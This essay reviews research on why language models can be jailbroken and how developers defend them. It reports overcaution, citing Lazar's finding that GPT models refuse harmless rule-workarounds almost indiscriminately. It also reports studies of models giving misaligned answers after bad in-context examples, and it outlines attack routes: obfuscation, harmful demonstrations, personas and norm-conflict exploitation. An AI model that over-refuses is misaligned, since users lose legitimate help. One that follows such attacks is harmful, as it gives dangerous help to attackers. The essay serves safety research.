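A persona picked up from a prompt may also be shallower than one produced by some kinds of training. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the model represents a statement as true. Prompts and in-context examples changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's results. Fine-tuning on in-character answers moved the relevant falsehoods only 5% of the way from "false" to "true" in Llama 3.3 70B, whereas fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data moved falsehoods about historical atrocities 28% of the way. The probe may be picking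 up plausibility rather than belief. Still, these results suggest that how closely in-context learning resembles fine-tuning depends on the kind of fine-tuning.

### Harmful answers to harmless questions

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If prompts act like fine-tuning, bad examples in a prompt should be able to have the same effect. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from the Gemini, Kimi K2, Grok and Qwen families and found that such examples can.

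Each prompt contained 16 harmless questions with bad answers, all from one field (medicine, finance or extreme sports), followed by a harmless question from outside that field. GPT-4o graded the answers, and those that were coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment counted as misaligned. Two Qwen models gave no misaligned answers, while Gemini 3 Pro gave them 21.4% of the time. In a second test, on nine of the models, the examples were merely false, like popular superstitions. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 24.2%, and only one model, from the Qwen family, stayed at zero. Among the affected models, rates ranged from roughly 1% to 24%. Without examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers.

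Gemini 3 Pro gave some misaligned answers after only two false examples. Larger models did worse than smaller ones from the same family in 5 of 9 comparisons, about the same in 3 and better in 1. Letting models reason before answering did not reliably help.

The user asks an innocent question, for instance about a child's reaction to peanuts, and gets a dangerous answer, so this is not a jailbreak. Nobody has to intend harm, since the bad examples could come from a document the system retrieved. The study therefore provides little evidence about how easily a criminal could extract dangerous instructions. But it supports a loose version of step 2, because narrow examples had broad effects in a prompt, as they do in training. The effects were much weaker than those of Yang and colleagues' fine-tuning, although the comparison is rough because the two studies measured different behaviour.

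Afonin and colleagues suggest that the models face a conflict between giving safe answers and continuing the pattern in the prompt. In a sample of reasoning that led to misaligned answers, 67% of the traces mentioned harm, danger or recklessness, so the models often recognised the problem and followed the pattern anyway. To test the idea, the researchers added a short instruction to the start of the prompt with false examples. The share of misaligned answers changed as follows:

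| Model | No instruction | Safety first | Context first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.2% | 1.2% | 41.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 3.8% | 0% | 7.5% |
| Grok 4 | 7.7% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 3.4% | 0% | 15.1% |

Grok 4 showed no rise when told to put context first, so the explanation may not fit every model. But for Gemini 3 Pro, two words about safety undid nearly all the effect of 16 examples. This result is easier to explain if the examples are one cue among several than if they have temporarily retrained the model. Adding such words is also an easy way to guard against accidents, but it gives weak protection against attackers, who can write their own instructions.

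### Can a model ignore only the harmful examples?

Millière's conclusion holds only if developers can't block the effect of harmful examples without giving up much of in-context learning. The most direct test uses prompts with many examples of an assistant misbehaving. The effect of such examples grows roughly as a power law in their number.

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. In 2024 Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuning against many-shot jailbreaking moved the line's starting point but didn't change its slope. This is discouraging because a better starting point only multiplies the number of examples an attacker needs by a fixed factor, and a longer context window can have room for them. Suppose that a model's resistance after $n$ examples is $C/n^{k}$, and that the attack works once resistance falls to 1. The attacker then needs $C^{1/k}$ examples, which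 is 100 if $C$ is 10 and $k$ is 0.5. Doubling $C$, which moves the starting point, raises the number to 400. Halving $k$ instead, which flattens the slope, raises it to 10,000, and if $k$ is zero no number of examples is enough.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, flattened the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, which mixed attacks that ended in a proper response with ordinary conversations and some number puzzles to preserve in-context learning. They think the disguised versions of the attack in their training data explain why they succeeded where Anil and colleagues had not. On three of four test sets, additional harmful examples no longer made the model more likely to misbehave, and on the fourth the slope became much shallower. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, the original model responded appropriately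 3% or 4% of the time, depending on the judge, while the fine-tuned model did so at least 97% of the time.

The model could still learn from harmless examples, and did as well as before at labelling strings of ones and zeros, a task it could work out only from examples in the prompt. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Its style suffered slightly, as AI judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations. On the belief account, training seems to have reduced how much harmful examples count as evidence, without affecting how much other examples count.

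Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues found something similar in transformers trained on linear problems. Training on manipulated prompts, from the start or afterwards, made the models significantly more robust, and the protection could extend to stronger attacks. But these models only solve linear problems and have no general helpfulness that the training could reduce, so the result provides less evidence about the trade-off between robustness and helpfulness.

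Ackerman and Panickssery's result calls for caution mainly because they trained against a known type of attack. They did not test fictional scenes or invented personas, which give the model no series of examples to discount. Their model was also small, with a context window of 8,192 tokens. On the test set where some slope remained, they projected that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or roughly 32,000 tokens. In 2023, Claude 2 could already process three times that much text.

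## The 2025 account: conflicting norms and shallow alignment

Ackerman and Panickssery's defence works against jailbreaks built from examples. These are only one of four kinds of jailbreak in Millière's second paper on the subject, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), which reuses much of the 2023 text but explains the failures differently.

Millière describes four ways to jailbreak a language model, which attackers often combine. Obfuscation disguises a request, for instance with a cipher or an uncommon language, so that the model can interpret it but doesn't classify it as forbidden. Demonstration uses harmful examples and impersonation uses personas, both of which Millière discussed in the 2023 paper. The fourth method exploits conflicts between the norms that safety training instils, and Millière considers it by far the most effective and the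 hardest to block.

### When norms conflict

A normative conflict arises when a set of norms requires an agent to do $\phi$ and also to do $\psi$, but the agent can't do both. Suppose that someone who claims to be a nurse asks a chatbot what dose of a common painkiller is fatal. Helpfulness favours answering, but harmlessness favours holding back in case the person means to use the information. Honesty can also conflict with harmlessness, when a true answer is dangerous, and with helpfulness, when a model that is too eager to please agrees with a user who is wrong.

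An attacker can exploit this in two ways, which both work against the developer's aims by using a disposition that the developer trained into the model. The prompt can create a real conflict between norms and make refusal seem to have bad consequences, or it can make one of the norms seem irrelevant, so that the model never treats the case as a conflict.

Millière thinks a far-fetched story helps the attacker mainly by making the request look unlike those in the safety training. He doesn't think models comply with such prompts because they fail to notice how implausible the stories are, since many effective stories are plausible and models can usually point out the implausible ones when asked.

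Millière doesn't compare success rates across the four routes, so "by far the most effective" is his judgement. The fourth category is also hard to separate from the others. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict whenever someone asks for something dangerous, so almost any successful jailbreak can be described as helpfulness overriding harmlessness. Even demonstration may work partly through this conflict, since Afonin and colleagues found that a short instruction to put safety first undid most of the effect of bad examples on Gemini 3 Pro.

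### How people resolve conflicts

Millière takes his account of a good response from moral philosophy. In 1930 W. D. Ross distinguished prima facie duties, which count in favour of an action but can give way to stronger ones, from what a person ought to do all things considered. If keeping a promise would mean failing to prevent a serious accident, the promise still counts, but preventing the accident counts for more. No fixed ranking of the two duties would be right in every case, because in another case the promise might be important and the harm trivial.

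Some psychologists use dual-process theories to describe how people do this weighing. Type 1 processes are fast, automatic and often emotional, while Type 2 processes are slow and deliberate. Type 2 processes can detect that an intuition clashes with a principle and override the intuition, but time pressure, distress and a heavy mental load make this less likely.

Social engineers, who talk people into breaching security, take advantage of this. A caller might pose as a colleague who has lost access to files just before a deadline. The employee has a duty to help colleagues and a duty to protect the files, and under pressure may simply help. An employee who stops to think can ask what would happen if they refused, or whether there is a safer way to help. According to Millière, ordinary language models have no equivalent of stopping to think. The wording of the prompt activates some dispositions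 more than others, and the strongest one determines the answer.

But if people can deliberate and still fall for these tricks, deliberation doesn't seem to be enough. Millière answers that people mostly fail when they don't deliberate, and that thoroughly trained officials are very hard to fool. AI systems don't get stressed or tired, so he thinks developers should aim to make them harder to fool than people.

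This reply is reasonable, but the comparison leaves out other advantages that people have. The employee can call the colleague back on a known number, and will remember a suspicious caller from the day before. A chatbot often has only the conversation to judge by, and an attacker who fails can start a new one. In the painkiller example, the model can't work out whether the user is a nurse by deliberating longer.

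### Two kinds of shallowness

Millière calls current safety training shallow partly because it hides abilities without removing them. He cites Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made each reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". It had already learned from ordinary text how such a sentence continues, so safety training can greatly reduce harmful answers by changing only the first few words.

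To see whether safety training really takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the two models at each position $k$ of a harmful answer, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that point, and each $\pi$ is a model's set of probabilities for the next token. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If there were only two possible tokens, one for refusing and one for complying, and safety training raised the probability of refusing from 10% to 99%, the divergence would be about 2.2.

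The chat model diverged from the base model much more over the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, it continued much as the base model would have. As the harmful opening got longer, the rate at which the chat models produced harmful content rose from near zero to over 50%. The same pattern helps explain why fine-tuning undoes safety training so quickly, since fine-tuning needs to change little beyond the opening tokens. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the rate for Llama 2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%.

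Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper. People who write example answers for training don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely penalised for continuing one. Qi and colleagues therefore trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made it more robust against several common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) goes further with a staged form of preference training. This training suppressed unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, on average across three models.

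Millière gives more weight to his other reason for calling the training shallow, which is that it rewards particular responses to particular prompts. He thinks that what a model learns this way applies only to similar prompts. A model that has learned to refuse questions about building a bomb will probably refuse questions about building a missile, but it may fail when the danger appears in an unfamiliar setting. Companies then train against each new attack only after they discover it.

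These two weaknesses are related, because a model that can stop partway through a harmful answer gets another chance to catch a request it misjudged at first. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harmfulness in a model's internal state become clearer as a harmful response gets longer. The signs are clearest when the researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the response and examine the model's state at those tokens. So the model often has the information it needs to stop, even while it continues.

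### Training models to reason about rules

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, but for Millière these amount to the missing deliberation only if the model meets four requirements. It must reliably detect conflicts between norms, even in new settings, and judge how much each norm matters in the case at hand. It must then resolve the conflict in a principled way, and its behaviour must follow from that resolution.

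In early 2025 Millière tried several prompts on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and still obtained harmful output, sometimes after safety concerns had appeared in its written reasoning. He gives no success rate, so the trials do not show how often R1 fails. R1's developers trained its reasoning largely on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and he concludes that being good at such problems does not automatically make a model good at weighing norms.

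He sees more promise in deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed for the company's o-series reasoning models and described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). The developers start with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. They put the relevant written safety rules in its system prompt, have it reason about them while answering difficult requests, and keep the best responses. Then they delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the resulting examples, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them unaided. Finally, they improve its reasoning through reinforcement learning, using scores from a reward model that is given the rules.

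In RLHF, by contrast, the model is never given the rules and has to infer them from examples. OpenAI reported that o1, trained with the new method, resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. Millière takes this as support for his diagnosis, since a model that had merely become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests along with more jailbreak attempts.

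But he does not think the method has solved the problem. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks, o1 still failed against 28% of attacks when testers used the most effective techniques. On a public platform where people compete to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

OpenAI's own illustration also falls short of what Millière asks for. In it, o1 decodes a request written in cipher, infers that the user is trying to trick it, finds the rule that applies and refuses. The model reasons well about the disguised request, but after that it only has to apply the rule. Ross's kind of weighing is for cases where rules conflict.

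### Do models still lack normative deliberation?

Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to claim that models can't reason about conflicting norms. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), an essay for the Cosmos Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the best models now probably reason about moral questions better than the median person. His research group tests models on such questions, and in one study it found that irrelevant detail hardly affected the models' ability to pick out the morally important features of a case.

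In another study, Lazar's group re-examined a test that scored models' analyses of moral dilemmas against criteria written by philosophers. The best models had scored only about 60% to 70%. The group gave models the same instructions as the philosophers and asked them to write their own criteria, which scored as high as 89% by the original scoring method. The earlier low scores therefore seem to be due at least partly to what the models had been asked to do.

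Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is knowing what the reasons support, from behavioural competence, which is acting accordingly. His positive results concern analytical competence. To test behavioural competence, his group asked models for harmless help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not refusal made sense, and Grok helped almost as indiscriminately. Claude and Gemini were better at telling when refusal made sense. Lazar blames how developers train the models, not a lack of ability.

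The GPT result is what Millière's account would predict of a trained habit, although here the habit led to too much refusal rather than too little. Another test checked whether models' preferences changed sensibly as an option became better or worse. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a base model, and they seemed less coherent on statements further from their safety training.

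So models now appear to do much better on Millière's first three requirements than on his fourth, which is that behaviour should follow from the reasoning. Lazar's studies don't settle how models would do under attack, because the distractions in them were morally irrelevant, whereas a good jailbreak supplies what looks like a moral reason to comply.

### Defences in late 2026

Greater general ability doesn't seem to make models more resistant to jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its robustness in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 ($R^2 = 0.097$, meaning that capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness). The effort companies put into defences seemed to matter much more. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in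 one system and over 7 hours in another released six months later. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and AISI had found one for every system it had tested. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that could produce universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Training has continued to improve the models themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the OpenAI safety overview, Astra also handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. That is a large improvement, but at a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker would need only about eight independent attempts for an even chance of success.

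Companies therefore add protection outside the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable 5, for the public, works alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests, jailbreak attempts and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5, for selected organisations, has some of these safeguards removed.

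Over 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with none of the tester's single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Such results are weaker evidence about long conversations or new techniques. Anthropic considers it "likely impossible" to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that they can be caught in time.

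The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those interventions were justified, and users who got Opus 4.8 still got an answer, so the figure doesn't measure how many requests were wrongly refused. But it also understates the effect on some users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so a biologist could lose the stronger model for much of a day's work while a novelist noticed nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the release, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions sometimes "comically" broad.

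The trade-off became visible within days of the launch in June. Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

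A September 2026 survey suggests that these drawbacks are common. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of defences on two small open models and found that their effectiveness depended heavily on the model and the attack. Some defences made the models slower, less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests. In agents, a filter could block an unsafe final answer after the system had already done something unsafe with its tools or memory.

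### Can the system make up for the model?

Strictly speaking, a filter does not affect Millière's argument. His claim is about language models, and a model that needs a second system to block its answers is still vulnerable. Developers acknowledge this when they release the same model with and without the safeguards. The distinction between model and filter matters in practice for open models, because anyone who downloads one can leave out the filter.

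Filters do weaken Millière's conclusion for a company that runs its own model, because what matters to it is the safety of the whole system. He mentions classifiers only as a defence against attacks that involve no conflict of norms, such as strings of meaningless text, which he thinks are easier to stop. He says that there is no universal automatic detector for attacks that exploit conflicts. But a classifier applied to the model's output can look for dangerous instructions without having to detect the conflict that led the model to produce them.

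An external control still has to decide what is dangerous, so it faces the same conflict between norms. The same description of a software flaw can help someone repair it or exploit it, which is why Lazar argues that external controls need normative competence too. Anthropic responds partly by blocking many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and partly by giving selected organisations fuller access. The second measure uses information about who is asking, which even a model with perfect judgement could not reliably get from a prompt.

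Another approach is to change the model's internal representations instead of training its answers. Millière objects that these methods sharply increase refusals of harmless requests, and that attackers can get around them too. He also opposes erasing dangerous knowledge, because much of it is useful and a model may need it to recognise a harmful request.

### The two papers compared

The 2023 paper attributes the problem to in-context learning, which language models can't do without, so protecting them against attacks should make them less useful. The 2025 paper instead attributes it to models' inability to weigh conflicting norms and act on the result. Training might give them this ability, and a model that had it should resist more attacks and refuse fewer harmless requests.

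In OpenAI's results, o1 and GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts, which fits the second account better. The fine-tuning that flattened the power law for bad examples while preserving harmless in-context learning also fits that account better. Neither result shows that the trade-off disappears altogether, and the Fable 5 classifiers still impose one in biology and cybersecurity.

The 2025 paper does not withdraw the earlier claim that the problem is intrinsically difficult, but its argument does not depend on that claim. The two explanations are compatible, since in-context learning could give a prompt its influence while a lack of deliberation leaves that influence unchecked. If both are right, however, the proposed remedy has a weakness, because a reasoning model deliberates by writing text into its own context window, where the attacker's text can affect what it writes. Millière warns that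 attackers can manipulate the reasoning itself, so teaching a model to deliberate may also require training it to discount some of the text in its context.
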